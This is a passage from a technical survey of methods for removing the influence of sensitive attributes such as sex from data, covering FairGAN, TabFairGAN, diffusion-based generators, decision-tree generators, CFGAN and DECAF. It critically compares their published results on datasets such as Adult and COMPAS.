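The results on Adult are weak. The best attacker's balanced error rate rose from 0.14 to 0.26, still far from the 0.5 of random guessing, and 69% of the women's edited records passed as men's. These results required putting the men's records through the network too. When Gambs left the men's records untouched, as the method's logic suggests, the error rate fell to 0.05, so the sexes were easier to tell apart than before any editing. This seems to be because the network leaves traces in the records it processes. In a separate test, classifiers could distinguish men's original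 records from copies made by a network that only copied them.

A more basic objection is that Fair Mapping treats men as the norm and women as deviations to correct. If it worked as intended, it would falsify only women's records, and a woman refused a loan would receive reasons that referred to an invented man. The edits could also harm women. If the network replaced a woman's part-time hours with typical male hours, the lender might approve a loan that she cannot repay.

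One argument for mapping women's records to resemble men's is that the lender's classifier may already favour male patterns, so women would benefit immediately. Moving both groups to a midpoint would share the distortion more equally, but the resulting records would resemble nobody's and might require a new classifier. Fair Mapping is easier to defend in another use that Gambs suggests, testing whether a classifier's decision changes when a woman's record is made to look like a man's. Even then, the mapped record is only a statistical match. Estimating what her record would have been had she been a man requires a causal model.

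### Erasing cues from photographs

Anyone can see what the network has changed in a photograph. Kairouz and colleagues applied their method to faces to hide gender. With little distortion, the network smoothed out details such as lip colour. With about twice as much, it gave some people a face of the opposite gender, and with more than three times as much, the pictures were often too blurred. A classifier's accuracy at recognising gender fell from 94% to about 62%, compared with 54.6% for always guessing "male". The average error in estimating age rose from 7.2 to 8.7 years.

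In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) worked with everyday scenes from two datasets, COCO for recognising objects and imSitu for recognising actions. They found that even when COCO was balanced so that each object appeared about equally often with men and women, an attacker could guess the person's gender from a classifier's object predictions 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Unlabelled features of the scene probably revealed the person's gender.

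They therefore trained a network to produce a mask that obscures parts of the picture. The network's loss rewards keeping the picture close to the original and its objects recognisable, and penalises anything that helps an adversary predict gender. The mask hid the whole person in some pictures and only the face or clothing in others. Objects such as frisbees, benches and skis remained visible.

The table compares the mask with other methods on the full, unbalanced COCO data. A higher F1 score means better object recognition.

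| Method | Gender guessed correctly from object predictions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 53.8 |
| Adversarial mask on the picture | 68.5% | 52.8 |
| Blacking out the person's outline | 65.7% | 48.7 |
| Adversary on the classifier's last convolutional layer | 64.9% | 52.5 |

The mask lowered the attacker's success by only two points. Using an adversary to hide gender inside the classifier, where nobody can inspect the result, worked better and reduced object recognition hardly any more than the mask did. The internal adversary also worked better on imSitu, where it lowered the attacker's success from 76.9% to 62.7%, while the mask lowered it to 71.3%.

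Even when the person was removed entirely, the attacker still guessed gender well above chance, because the objects in a picture are correlated with gender. An attacker given only the correct object labels could guess gender correctly 67.7% of the time. All these attackers worked from labels or predictions. Wang and colleagues did not report how well a new attacker could recover gender from the masked pictures themselves, so anyone who wanted to publish such pictures would have to test that first.

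## Generating a new dataset without the attribute's influence

An organisation can publish artificial records, including artificial outcomes, instead of editing real people's records. But anyone who trains a classifier on the artificial data will use it on real people with unaltered records, so the main question is whether fairness carries over from the artificial population to the real one.

### How FairGAN works

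Xu and Zhang (2018), in *FairGAN*, added a third network to the usual two. The generator takes random numbers z and a value of S, and outputs the other columns X and the outcome Y for an artificial person with that S. The program supplies men and women in their real proportions. *On the Fairness of Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2021) found that ordinary GANs may favour some groups during training and then generate the groups unevenly, which is another reason to condition on the group.

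The result then goes to two networks. The discriminator D receives the whole record, including S, and estimates the probability that it is real. The adversary A receives only X and Y and estimates the probability that S = 1. The generator is trained to make both networks fail.

Categorical columns are hard for any GAN because the generator learns from small changes that would make its output more convincing, and there is no small change from "divorced" to "widowed". FairGAN uses the solution from medGAN, an earlier generator of patient records. Before the main training, an autoencoder learns to compress real records into lists of numbers and to rebuild the records from them. The generator then produces such a list, and the autoencoder's decoder turns it into a record. The list can change by small amounts, and the training signal can pass back through the decoder to the generator. Because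 the decoder learned from biased records, FairGAN keeps adjusting it along with the generator.

The complete objective is

$$\min_{G,Dec}\ \max_{D,A}\ \mathbb{E}_{real}[\log D(X,Y,S)] + \mathbb{E}_{gen}[\log(1-D(X,Y,S))] + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{gen}[\log A(X,Y)\mid S=1] + \mathbb{E}_{gen}[\log(1-A(X,Y))\mid S=0]\Big)$$

The first two terms reward realism, and the part multiplied by λ rewards hiding S. Training proceeds as follows:

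```
train the autoencoder on real records; keep its decoder, Dec
repeat
    real ← a batch of real records (X, Y, S)
    fake ← Dec(G(z, S)), with S, for random z and S in its real proportions
    adjust D to raise           mean log D(real) + mean log(1 − D(fake))
    adjust G and Dec to lower   mean log(1 − D(fake))
    fake1, fake0 ← equal batches of (X, Y) generated with S = 1 and S = 0
    adjust A to raise           mean log A(fake1) + mean log(1 − A(fake0))
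    adjust G and Dec to lower   λ × [mean log A(fake1) + mean log(1 − A(fake0))]
```

The paper's printed algorithm omits λ from the last line, so copying it literally gives λ = 1. The equal batches in the second half give both groups the same weight, even though Adult has twice as many men as women.

On the Adult dataset, Xu and Zhang trained the autoencoder for 200 passes through the data. They then trained the generator for 2,000 passes without the adversary and 2,000 more with it, so that the generator learned to produce realistic records before it was trained to hide each person's sex.

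### Two aims that cannot both succeed

By the earlier calculation for an ordinary GAN, the best discriminator's score is −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between real and generated records. The adversary's part is λ times a score of the same form, with the two generated groups in place of real and generated records. Adding the two parts gives

$$-(1+\lambda)\log 4 \;+\; 2\,JSD\big(P_{data}(x,y,s)\,\|\,P_G(x,y,s)\big) \;+\; 2\lambda\,JSD\big(P_G(x,y \mid S=1)\,\|\,P_G(x,y \mid S=0)\big)$$

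The paper prints the constant as −(2 + λ) log 4, a slip that has no effect on training.

Generated men and women differ exactly as much as real ones do if the first divergence is zero, and don't differ at all if the second is zero. On biased data, the generator can therefore bring either divergence to zero or compromise between them, but it can't bring both to zero.

As in Zhao and Gordon's bound for classifiers, a generator that eliminates the 19.9-point income gap in the Adult dataset must change the men's and women's rates by at least 19.9 points in total. The generated data then misstates the incomes of at least one sex. This is intended if the recorded incomes are unjust, but it makes the data unsuitable for a statistics office that wants to publish accurate totals.

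### Results on Adult

Xu and Zhang compared FairGAN (λ = 1) with an ordinary GAN and two naive alternatives. The first naive generator learns to imitate the income label and every other column except sex, then labels each artificial person "man" or "woman" at random. The second uses an adversary, but its discriminator never receives S, so it cannot compare the generated men with real men. Its ideal solution is to draw both sexes from the same mixture of real men and real women, which again makes the sex column meaningless.

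The researchers then trained classifiers on each dataset, without the sex column, and tested them on both artificial and real people. The table gives the results for a linear support vector machine.

| Training data | Parity gap in the data | Classifier's gap on artificial people | Classifier's gap on real people | Accuracy on real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.199 | – | 0.178 | 84.7% |
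| Ordinary GAN | 0.180 | 0.134 | 0.171 | 83.6% |
| First naive generator | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.158 | 83.4% |
| Second naive generator | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.158 | 83.6% |
| FairGAN | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.046 | 82.2% |

The naive generators have the best results in the table when tested on artificial people, but they barely reduce the disparity among real people. Classifiers trained on their data have a gap of 15.8 points on real people, compared with 17.8 for classifiers trained on real data. Assigning sex at random hides the disparity from anyone who measures it with the random labels, but "Husband" and long working hours still predict high income, and both are still more common among real men. A vendor who reports fairness only on synthetic data could be selling a generator that works no better than these.

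FairGAN did much better on real people. It cut the gap by about three-quarters but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, which is more than a quarter of the classifier's advantage over predicting "low income" for everyone.

The results were also unstable. The gap of 0.046 is an average over five generated datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.042, so an organisation that generates only one dataset could easily get a gap near zero or near 0.09. With a decision tree as the classifier, the average gap on real people was 0.075, about half the gap of 0.155 after training on real data. FairGAN's data were also not independent of sex, since a linear attacker could still predict it with a balanced error rate of 0.39.

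### Why fair synthetic data can train an unfair classifier

To explain FairGAN's advantage, Xu and Zhang argue that because the generator receives S, each artificial person's S is the real one. They conclude that if the other columns are independent of S, a classifier trained on the synthetic data will satisfy demographic parity on real people.

A classifier trained on synthetic data that is independent of the sensitive attribute can still make predictions about real people that depend on it, because those predictions use real people's records, which may still be correlated with the attribute. An encoder's guarantee covers new applicants only because the encoder transforms their records first, which FairGAN does not do.

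Extending the paper's toy example shows the problem. Its single column, x, follows a normal curve with a spread of 0.5, centred on 1 in one group and on 3 in the other. Suppose that people have high incomes exactly when x is above 2, and that FairGAN works perfectly and generates two identical groups centred on 2. Half of each generated group then has a high income, so the parity gap is zero.

A classifier trained on these people learns the rule "high income if x is above 2". On the real groups, it predicts high income for 97.7% of one and 2.3% of the other, a gap of 95 points. (If 0.5 is the variance instead of the standard deviation, the gap is 84 points.) Training on the original data would have produced an equally large gap.

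The same problem arises in less extreme cases than the toy example, whenever income depends on the other columns by the same rule for men and women. Replacing any generator's rule for assigning incomes with the real one, while leaving the other columns as they are, cannot increase either divergence in FairGAN's objective. This is because the divergence between complete records is never smaller than the divergence between their other columns alone, and the two are equal when both sides follow the same income rule. The ideal FairGAN therefore keeps the real rule, whatever the value of λ. A flexible classifier with enough data will learn that rule and reproduce the original gap on real people.

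The improvement on Adult has several possible explanations, which Xu and Zhang did not separate. The income rule may differ between men and women whose other columns are the same, in which case the generator has to blend the two rules. Training may have ended far from the ideal solution and weakened the link between income and columns such as marital status. Simple classifiers may also have been affected by the changed mix of people. Xu and Zhang's measurement on real people is still good evidence that FairGAN helped on Adult, but the theory gives no reason to expect the same on another dataset, so each new dataset needs its own test on real people.

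### Two GANs that alter mainly the outcome

*Fairness GAN* (Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues, 2018) generates images together with their labels. One part of its discriminator predicts S from the generated label, and another predicts S from the generated image. The generator is trained to make the first prediction fail, which breaks the link between S and the label. It is also trained to make the second succeed, so that S stays visible in the image and a picture of a woman, for example, remains recognisable as one.

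One test used 202,599 photographs of celebrities, which human raters had labelled as attractive or not, with the person's sex as S. The paper reports that its "demographic parity" measure improved from 0.045 to 0.026, but this measure is actually accuracy parity, the difference between the groups' error rates. The demographic parity gap can be calculated from the published error rates. A classifier trained on the original photographs rated 71% of the women and 21% of the men attractive, while one trained on the generated photographs rated 71% of the women and 32% of the men attractive. The gap fell from 50 points to 39, a poor trade-off for an increase in the overall error rate from 20% to 29%.

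Rajabi and Garibay (2021), in *TabFairGAN*, returned to tables and simplified the design. Their generator produces every column, including S. A critic based on the Wasserstein distance replaces the discriminator, and there is no adversary for S. The program simply measures the parity gap in each batch of artificial people and adds it to the generator's loss:

$$-\,\text{average critic score} \;+\; \lambda_f\,\big[P_G(Y=1 \mid S=1) - P_G(Y=1 \mid S=0)\big]$$

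where S = 1 is the advantaged group. This is more stable than a contest among three networks, but it has two weaknesses. The penalty uses the signed difference, so the loss keeps falling after the groups become equal, and a long training run could reverse the gap. Only the critic and a short second phase hold it back: on Adult, the researchers trained for 170 passes without the penalty and 30 with it. The penalty also concerns only the outcome and does nothing directly about proxies.

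Tests on four datasets, with a decision tree as the classifier, show how much fairness disappears on the way to real people.

| Dataset and S | Gap in real data | Gap in generated data | Classifier's gap on real people | Accuracy after training on real / generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.195 | 0.009 | 0.082 | 81.6% / 77.3% |
| Bank marketing, age | 0.126 | 0.001 | 0.060 | 87.9% / 85.4% |
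| COMPAS, race | 0.258 | 0.009 | 0.208 | 90.3% / 86.0% |
| Law school, race | 0.302 | 0.024 | 0.153 | 85.4% / 84.7% |

In all four cases the generated data look almost perfectly fair, but the classifier's gap on real people is between 6 and 21 points. The gap is largest on COMPAS. Rajabi and Garibay traced this to a column that records how closely the authorities supervise each defendant, which has a correlation of 0.76 with the risk score used as the outcome. The classifier could rely on that column regardless of how the generator changed the overall rates. On Adult, an accuracy of 77.3% is barely better than predicting "low income" for everyone.

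### Diffusion models

Most new generators for images, and many for tables, are diffusion models instead of GANs. During training, the program adds random noise to real records in many small steps, and a network learns to estimate the noise. To create a new record, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until it has a plausible record of a person. The network does not compete with a second one, so training avoids the swings that occur in GANs.

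Yang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Balanced Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Diffusion Models*, built a fair version, which later work calls FairTabDDPM. Their network learns to estimate the noise ε in a partly cleaned record z with and without information about the person. In simplified form, each step uses

$$\varepsilon(z) + w\Big(\big[\varepsilon(z,y) - \varepsilon(z)\big] + \mu\big[\varepsilon(z,s) - \varepsilon(z)\big]\Big)$$

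The first bracket steers the record towards the chosen outcome y, and the second steers it towards the chosen group s. The weight w sets how strongly they steer. The factor μ switches off the group's influence on any part of the record where it would differ too much from the outcome's influence.

The program makes the data fair by drawing the outcome y at its real rate and drawing the sensitive attribute s separately, with equal numbers in each group. Of 1,000 artificial people based on Adult, about 250 have high incomes, and about half of those are women, compared with 15% in the real data. Because the artificial women are as likely to have high incomes as the men, a classifier gains nothing by inferring sex from the other columns to predict income, but FairGAN's objective does not guarantee this.

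A gap can remain because men and women still differ in columns that predict income for other reasons, such as working hours. In the toy example, where x alone determines income, this method would not narrow the gap.

*FairDiffuseVQVAE* (Nagesh, Bagheri and Rahmani, 2026) handles realism and fairness separately. An autoencoder first learns to describe each record with eight entries from a codebook of 1,024. To generate a new record, the program picks eight entries at random and decodes them into a rough version. It then picks a value of S, with each group equally likely, and a diffusion network uses that value to refine the record in 50 steps.

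This only makes the groups equally large, although the paper states that it satisfies demographic parity "by construction". If the network has learned that 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, generating equal numbers of men and women changes neither rate. Unlike FairTabDDPM, the program does not choose the outcome independently of S.

Both studies trained classifiers on generated data and tested them on real records from Adult, Bank marketing and COMPAS. They report a parity ratio, which is the lower group's selection rate divided by the higher group's, so 1 means parity. The odds ratio is the lower of two such ratios, one computed among people whose true outcome was favourable and the other among people whose true outcome was not. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random person with the favourable outcome above a random person without it, so guessing would give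 0.5.

| Classifier trained on | Parity ratio, Adult | Parity ratio, average | Odds ratio, average | AUC, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.309 | 0.462 | 0.402 | 0.891 |
| TabFairGAN | 0.554 | 0.447 | 0.416 | 0.816 |
| FairTabDDPM | 0.543 | 0.684 | 0.714 | 0.847 |
| FairDiffuseVQVAE | 0.533 | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.708 |

On Adult, TabFairGAN is slightly fairer than FairTabDDPM but has a slightly lower AUC. FairTabDDPM's clear lead in the averages comes from the other two datasets. Much of that lead seems to depend on whether the classifier can use S itself. In another test, Yang and colleagues replaced the S column in each generated dataset with random values. TabFairGAN's average parity ratio then rose to 0.662, and FairTabDDPM's fell to 0.658. FairTabDDPM still had the higher AUC, 0.847 against 0.820.

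The same test confirms the weakness of the naive generators. Randomising S in the real Adult data left the parity ratio almost unchanged at 0.307.

FairDiffuseVQVAE's scores should be treated with more caution. Nagesh and colleagues say the model improves on FairTabDDPM's parity ratio by 47% and doubles its odds ratio. But most of the fairness figures they list for FairTabDDPM are the ones Yang and colleagues reported for TabDDPM, a diffusion model with no fairness mechanism. Against the correct figures, FairDiffuseVQVAE's parity ratio is 3% higher and its odds ratio is lower. Even that comparison is rough, because the two studies used different classifiers and split the data differently.

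The new model's AUC is also 14 points lower, and on COMPAS it is only 0.609. A classifier that has learned little about the outcome may treat the groups alike for that reason alone. The results varied greatly between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.24 for the parity ratio on Bank marketing.

The drawback of FairTabDDPM is that it generates data slowly. Yang and colleagues needed about 20 minutes to generate a dataset the size of the training data with it, compared with 0.3 seconds with TabFairGAN.

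### Decision trees

*TABFAIRGDT* (Panagiotou, Ronval and colleagues, 2025) generates data one column at a time, using decision trees instead of neural networks. It draws the first column from the real values. For each later column, it trains a tree on the real data to predict that column from the ones before it. The tree sorts each artificial person into a leaf, which is a group of similar real people, and the program draws the person's value at random from that group. The program generates S second to last and the outcome last.

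The program intervenes only in the outcome. It identifies leaves where switching the predicted outcome would narrow the parity gap, and selects those that narrow it most for each unit of accuracy lost, until the predicted gap is gone. In each selected leaf, it changes the probability p of a favourable outcome to

$$(1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda\,(1-p)$$

If 80% of a leaf's real members have high incomes, λ = 0.3 reduces the artificial members' chance to 62%, and λ = 1 reduces it to 20%. (The paper's own example gives zero for λ = 1, which contradicts its formula.)

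This method addresses the weakness in the reasoning behind FairGAN. The leaves depend on columns other than S, so changing their outcomes changes the rule that connects those columns to income. A classifier trained on the new data learns the changed rule and applies it to real people. In the toy example, the program could switch outcomes above and below the cut-off of 2 to narrow the gap, but only by making income harder to predict.

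Panagiotou and colleagues compared their trees with TabFairGAN on six datasets, testing a boosted-tree classifier on real people:

| Dataset | Gap: real data | Gap: TabFairGAN | Gap: TABFAIRGDT | AUC: real data | AUC: TabFairGAN | AUC: TABFAIRGDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.178 | 0.043 | 0.078 | 0.926 | 0.830 | 0.906 |
| Dutch census | 0.188 | 0.163 | 0.062 | 0.896 | 0.883 | 0.873 |
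| Bank marketing | 0.038 | 0.071 | 0.025 | 0.931 | 0.716 | 0.919 |
| KDD census | 0.046 | 0.181 | 0.020 | 0.948 | 0.827 | 0.935 |
| Utah incomes | 0.196 | 0.086 | 0.128 | 0.889 | 0.840 | 0.870 |
| Alabama incomes | 0.111 | 0.025 | 0.066 | 0.857 | 0.822 | 0.844 |

The GAN achieved the smaller gap on three of the six datasets, including Adult. But on two others its gap was larger than that from training on real data, and on five of the six its AUC was lower than the trees'. The trees narrowed the gap on every dataset, by about half on average, and reduced AUC by less than 2%, but they never came close to removing the gap, even with λ at its maximum. The GAN would still be the better choice for an organisation that needs near-parity on data like Adult and can accept the loss of accuracy.

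The trees are also much faster. For 10,000 records with ten columns, training and generation took about one second on an ordinary processor, while TabFairGAN took 72 seconds on a graphics card. The trees' records were more realistic too. A classifier trained to tell generated records from real ones had an average AUC of 0.54 on the trees' records and 0.83 on TabFairGAN's.

Some of TabFairGAN's mistakes were obvious, such as the significant number of male "wives" and female "husbands" it generated on Adult. A method such as FairGAN, which tries to make every column independent of S, is meant to produce such records, because independence requires "Husband" to be equally common in both sexes. That may be tolerable in income data, but a medical dataset with pregnant men could mislead researchers.

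TABFAIRGDT avoids these combinations by leaving the link between sex and the relationship column intact. Its records therefore reveal sex as clearly as real ones do, so the method is unsuitable for a publisher who wants to conceal S as well as narrow a gap. Generators such as CFGAN and DECAF use a causal graph to decide which links to cut, a middle option between cutting every link to S and altering only the outcome.

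## Removing only the causal effects judged unfair

To decide which links between the sensitive attribute and the outcome to cut, a designer needs a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows state which variables directly influence which others. Suppose a company studies pay using four columns: sex (S, which is 1 for men), a job-relevant qualification (Q), marital status (M, which is 1 for married people) and high income (Y). It might draw this graph:

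```
S → Q → Y
S → M → Y
S → Y
```

The arrow from S to Q could mean that women have had less access to training, and the arrow from S to Y that employers pay women less than men with the same qualification and marital status. In a hypothetical population, 50% of the men and 30% of the women are qualified, and 60% of the men and 35% of the women are married. A person's chance of a high income is

$$P(Y=1) = 0.10 + 0.30\,Q + 0.20\,M + 0.04\,S$$

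This gives 41% of men and 26% of women high incomes, a gap of 15 points.

An intervention, written do(S = 1), sets S to 1 for everyone, deletes any arrows into S, and lets the columns further along the arrows respond. Nobody can assign people a sex, so this is a calculation on the graph and not an experiment. The total effect compares the two interventions:

$$TE = P(Y=1 \mid do(S=1)) - P(Y=1 \mid do(S=0)) = 0.41 - 0.26 = 0.15$$

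Here the total effect equals the parity gap because nothing in the graph influences S. The two would differ if S were religion and people in a rich region were more likely to follow one religion. The parity gap would then include the region's effect on income, but the total effect would not.

A path-specific effect is the change in the outcome when S changes along only some paths. If women had the same marriage rate as men and everything else stayed the same, the share of women with high incomes would rise from 26% to 31%, so the effect through marriage is 5 percentage points.

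| Path | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Through qualification | 0.30 × (0.50 − 0.30) | 6 points |
| Through marital status | 0.20 × (0.60 − 0.35) | 5 points |
| Direct | 0.04 | 4 points |

The effects add up to 15 only because the formula is a simple sum. If marriage raised income only for qualified people, the effect of each path would depend on the values along the other paths.

### Which paths are unfair?

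Demographic parity requires the company to remove all 15 points. A manager who considers the qualification essential to the job would remove only 9, arguing that the other 6 reflect a real difference in skill. A critic could reply that women had less access to the training, so the qualification passes on an earlier injustice. Both can accept the same graph and numbers and still disagree about which paths are unfair, because that is a moral judgement that more data will not settle. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) notes that a column can be a legitimate explanation in one account and a proxy for accumulated disadvantage in another.

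Parity can also hide discrimination. Suppose the marriage rates are equal, women are the better-qualified group by 20 points, and employers directly favour men by 6 points. The two effects cancel, so men and women have equal rates of high income even though a woman earns less than an equally qualified man. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) shows that setting the parity gap to zero in training is almost never enough to make causal measures of fairness behave well.

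### CausalGAN: one small network per variable

A generator that can cut individual paths has to keep them separate in the first place. Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues (2017), in *CausalGAN*, achieved this by wiring the generator like the causal graph. For the company's graph, it would consist of four small networks:

$$S = f_S(Z_S), \quad Q = f_Q(S, Z_Q), \quad M = f_M(S, Z_M), \quad Y = f_Y(S, Q, M, Z_Y)$$

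Each network receives the columns with arrows into its own column, plus its own random numbers Z, which represent everything the graph leaves out. A discriminator compares complete artificial records with real ones, as in any GAN. After training, the program can intervene on S by replacing f_S with a constant and running the other networks as before.

Kocaoglu and colleagues demonstrated the difference between selecting and intervening on photographs of celebrities, using a causal graph with an arrow from gender to moustache. Selecting the generated people who have moustaches gives only men. Intervening to give everybody a moustache also produces women with moustaches, since a moustache does not change a person's gender.

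The method relies on the known result that two causal models with the same graph and the same distribution of records imply the same effects for every intervention. A generator that imitates the data perfectly therefore also simulates interventions correctly, provided that the graph is correct, no hidden variable influences two of the columns, and every combination of values occurs in the data. The photographs include no women with moustaches, so the network had to extrapolate, which worked only if training stopped early enough. A generator trained on Adult would have a similar problem with records of men listed as "wives".

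Kocaoglu and colleagues note that a generator built on the wrong causal graph can still match the real data but give wrong results for interventions. Suppose 45% of married people and 6% of unmarried people have high incomes. A generator can reproduce these figures exactly whether it draws marital status first and then income, or income first and then marital status. Making everyone unmarried lowers the rate of high incomes to 6% in the first generator but leaves it unchanged in the second. A discriminator cannot identify the right generator, because both produce records with the same distribution.

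### CFGAN: two generators and two discriminators

In *Achieving Causal Fairness through Generative Adversarial Networks*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) turned this design into a fairness method called CFGAN. They aimed to improve on FairGAN, which removes every correlation with S, whether or not S caused it.

CFGAN has two generators wired according to the graph. G₁ generates ordinary records. G₂ generates records under an intervention, with S fixed at 1 or 0. The two share their weights and random numbers for every column except S, so they describe the same artificial people under different conditions. One discriminator, D₁, compares G₁'s records with real ones. The other, D₂, receives only the outcomes from G₂ and tries to tell whether they came from do(S = 1) or do(S = 0). The complete game is

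$$\min_{G_1,G_2}\ \max_{D_1,D_2}\ J_1(G_1,D_1) + \lambda\, J_2(G_2,D_2)$$

where J₁ is the discriminator's usual score for telling real records from artificial ones, J₂ is the same kind of score for telling the two interventions apart, and λ is the fairness weight.

G₁ might turn one set of random numbers into a record of an unmarried, unqualified woman with a low income. G₂ uses the same numbers twice. With S = 0 it produces the same record, and with S = 1 it might produce a record of a married, unqualified man with a high income. If many such pairs differ in income, D₂ can detect the intervention, and training adjusts the shared weights until D₂ no longer can. G₁ also uses those weights, so the records it produces for publication change as well.

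To remove only an indirect effect, Xu, Wu and colleagues change what G₂ passes along each arrow. Suppose the company objects only to the path through marital status. The marital-status network receives S = 1 or S = 0, but the qualification network always receives S = 0. The income network then receives the changed marital status, the unchanged qualification and S = 0. Any difference in income that D₂ detects must have come through marital status.

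For counterfactual fairness, the program first generates a record with G₁ and checks whether it fits a chosen description, such as a white person born in the United States. If it does, G₂ reuses the record's random numbers with both values of S, so D₂ compares outcomes within that group instead of the whole population. Fairness for a group defined by two columns is much weaker than fairness for each individual, whose counterfactual the data may not determine.

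In the total-effect version, D₂ receives only incomes, so it cannot distinguish between ways of making them equal. In the company's example, training could leave the 6 points through qualification and the 5 through marriage in place and change the direct effect from +4 to −11. The total effect would be zero, but the published data would contain direct discrimination against men. D₁ discourages such a large change but does not rule it out.

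### CFGAN's results on Adult

Xu, Wu and colleagues reduced every column of Adult to two values to make the graph easier to learn. S was sex, the unfair indirect paths were those through marital status, and they counted an effect of up to 0.05 as fair. The χ² distance measures how far the generated data are from the real data. PSE-DR, an earlier method without neural networks, edits the causal model and draws new records from it.

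| Data | Total effect | Indirect effect | χ² distance | Accuracy (support vector machine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.194 | 0.175 | 0 | 81.8% |
| CausalGAN | 0.172 | 0.151 | 14,482 | 81.4% |
| FairGAN | 0.002 | 0.013 | 41,931 | 80.9% |
| PSE-DR | – | 0.024 | 12,468 | 80.7% |
| CFGAN, total effect | 0.010 | – | 14,566 | 81.3% |
| CFGAN, indirect effect | – | 0.003 | 19,724 | 80.4% |

CFGAN almost eliminated the total effect while staying about three times closer to the real data than FairGAN. Nearly all of its distance from the real data seems to come from imperfect imitation, since CausalGAN, which isn't trained for fairness, was just as far from it. CFGAN had less of an advantage on the indirect effect. PSE-DR also met the 0.05 threshold, stayed closer to the real data and gave a slightly more accurate classifier, so removing the effect along a path doesn't necessarily require a GAN.

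The counterfactual test used four groups defined by race and native country, in which the effect of sex ranged from 0.127 to 0.202. CFGAN reduced this range to between −0.048 and 0.021. The effect of −0.048 only just meets the threshold and is a reversal of the original effect in that group. The classifier's accuracy was 81.3%.

A rival method that used only columns not influenced by sex had an effect of exactly zero in all four groups and an accuracy of 76.15% with every kind of classifier. The classifiers were probably predicting "low income" for everyone. The study used 65,123 records, which is 16,281 more than Adult contains, and the dataset's standard test file has 16,281 records. If the researchers counted that file twice, low earners make up 76.15% of the data. CFGAN's accuracies should therefore be judged within a range of less than six percentage points, and removing the indirect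 effect lowered accuracy by about a quarter of that range.

A more serious gap is that the table reports effects in the generated data and the classifiers' accuracy, but no effects in the classifiers' predictions about real people. FairGAN and TabFairGAN both looked fairer on artificial people than on real ones, and CFGAN's design does not rule out the same problem.

### Reweighting real people instead

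Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Fairness-Guided Dataset Reweighting using Neural Networks*, kept CFGAN's two linked networks but weighted real records instead of generating artificial ones. A discriminator is trained to distinguish the outcomes predicted under the two interventions, and the method lowers the weights of records whose predicted outcomes depend most on S. A limit on how much the weights can vary keeps the method from effectively deleting large parts of the data.

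On Adult, reweighting reduced the total effect from 0.185 to 0.002, while CFGAN reduced it to 0.011. The reweighted data were also closer to the original, with a Wasserstein distance of about 0.7, compared with 1.8 for CFGAN and 5.2 for FairGAN. The ranking was the same on COMPAS. The classifiers' accuracies differed by about one percentage point, less than their standard deviations.

The weights are worrying, however, because they made the data fairer to women partly by making a racial minority count for less. Older people from Europe and Asia tended to receive the highest weights, and young Black people from Caribbean countries such as Jamaica and Haiti received low ones. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as showing that income depends least on sex in the first group and most in the second. A team that uses such weights should check how they affect every other protected group before training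 on the weighted data.

### DECAF: cutting arrows after training

*DECAF* (2021) also gives each column its own small network and generates causes before their effects. Unlike CFGAN, it does nothing about fairness during training. The discriminator only enforces realism, and the generator learns to reproduce the biased data as closely as possible.

The program removes the bias by cutting arrows when it generates new records. To cut the arrow from marital status to income, it gives the income network a surrogate value, such as one drawn at random from the whole population, instead of the artificial person's own marital status. The person's record still contains their own marital status, but it no longer affects their income. Because the trained networks don't change, an organisation can generate one dataset for each definition of fairness without retraining.

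DECAF's definition of fair data addresses FairGAN's weakness. Let P′ be the distribution of the synthetic data and P the distribution of the real people on whom the classifier will be used. P′ is fair if the best possible predictor of Y trained on P′ satisfies the chosen fairness definition when applied to P. A 2022 talk, *Fair Synthetic Data Does not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models*, supports this definition by confirming that a classifier trained on TabFairGAN's data can be unfair.

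### Which arrows to cut

The best predictor of income does not need every column. It needs the columns with arrows into income, the columns that income influences, and any other direct causes of those. Given their values, the rest add nothing. DECAF therefore cuts arrows until none of the columns in this set would make the predictions unfair:

- For fairness through unawareness, the set must not include S. The program cuts any arrow between S and Y. If S and Y both influence another column, it also cuts one of the two arrows into that column.
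- For demographic parity, the set must not include any column that the graph links to S among real people. The program cuts the arrows between Y and all such columns.
- For conditional fairness, designers name columns that they accept as explanations. The program then cuts the arrows between Y and any column that would still be linked to S among people with the same values in the accepted columns.

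We can apply the rules to the company's graph after adding the region where a person lives, which affects pay but has no link to sex. The last column of the table shows how far apart real men's and women's average predicted chances of a high income would be.

| Criterion | Arrows into income that DECAF cuts | Columns the best predictor still uses | Gap on real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Sex, qualification, marital status, region | 15 points |
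| Unawareness | Sex | Qualification, marital status, region | 11 points |
| Conditional fairness, accepting qualification | Sex, marital status | Qualification, region | 6 points |
| Demographic parity | Sex, marital status, qualification | Region | 0 points |

DECAF keeps the arrows from sex to qualification and marital status in every row. Artificial men are still married more often than artificial women, so DECAF's records, like TABFAIRGDT's, still reveal sex. The classifier is fair because those columns don't help it predict the artificial incomes.

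Under these rules, enforcing demographic parity can make the data much less useful for prediction. In the earlier toy example, where a single column, x, determined income, DECAF would cut the arrow from x to income. This would close the gap but leave nothing from which to predict income.

The guarantee has two other limits. It applies only to the best possible predictor, whereas a classifier trained on a small dataset may use a column because of a chance correlation. It also covers only the outcome the designer named. If the company cuts arrows into income and a customer uses the same data to predict working hours, the guarantee does not apply.

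### DECAF's results

On Adult, a classifier trained on DECAF's data without any cuts had an AUC of 0.781. Under the two milder criteria, unawareness and conditional fairness, the AUC was between 0.765 and 0.769. Under demographic parity it fell to 0.672. Since guessing gives 0.5, the milder criteria removed about 5% of the classifier's advantage over guessing, and parity removed 39%. The loss under parity is large because its rules cut every column linked to sex, not just marital status.

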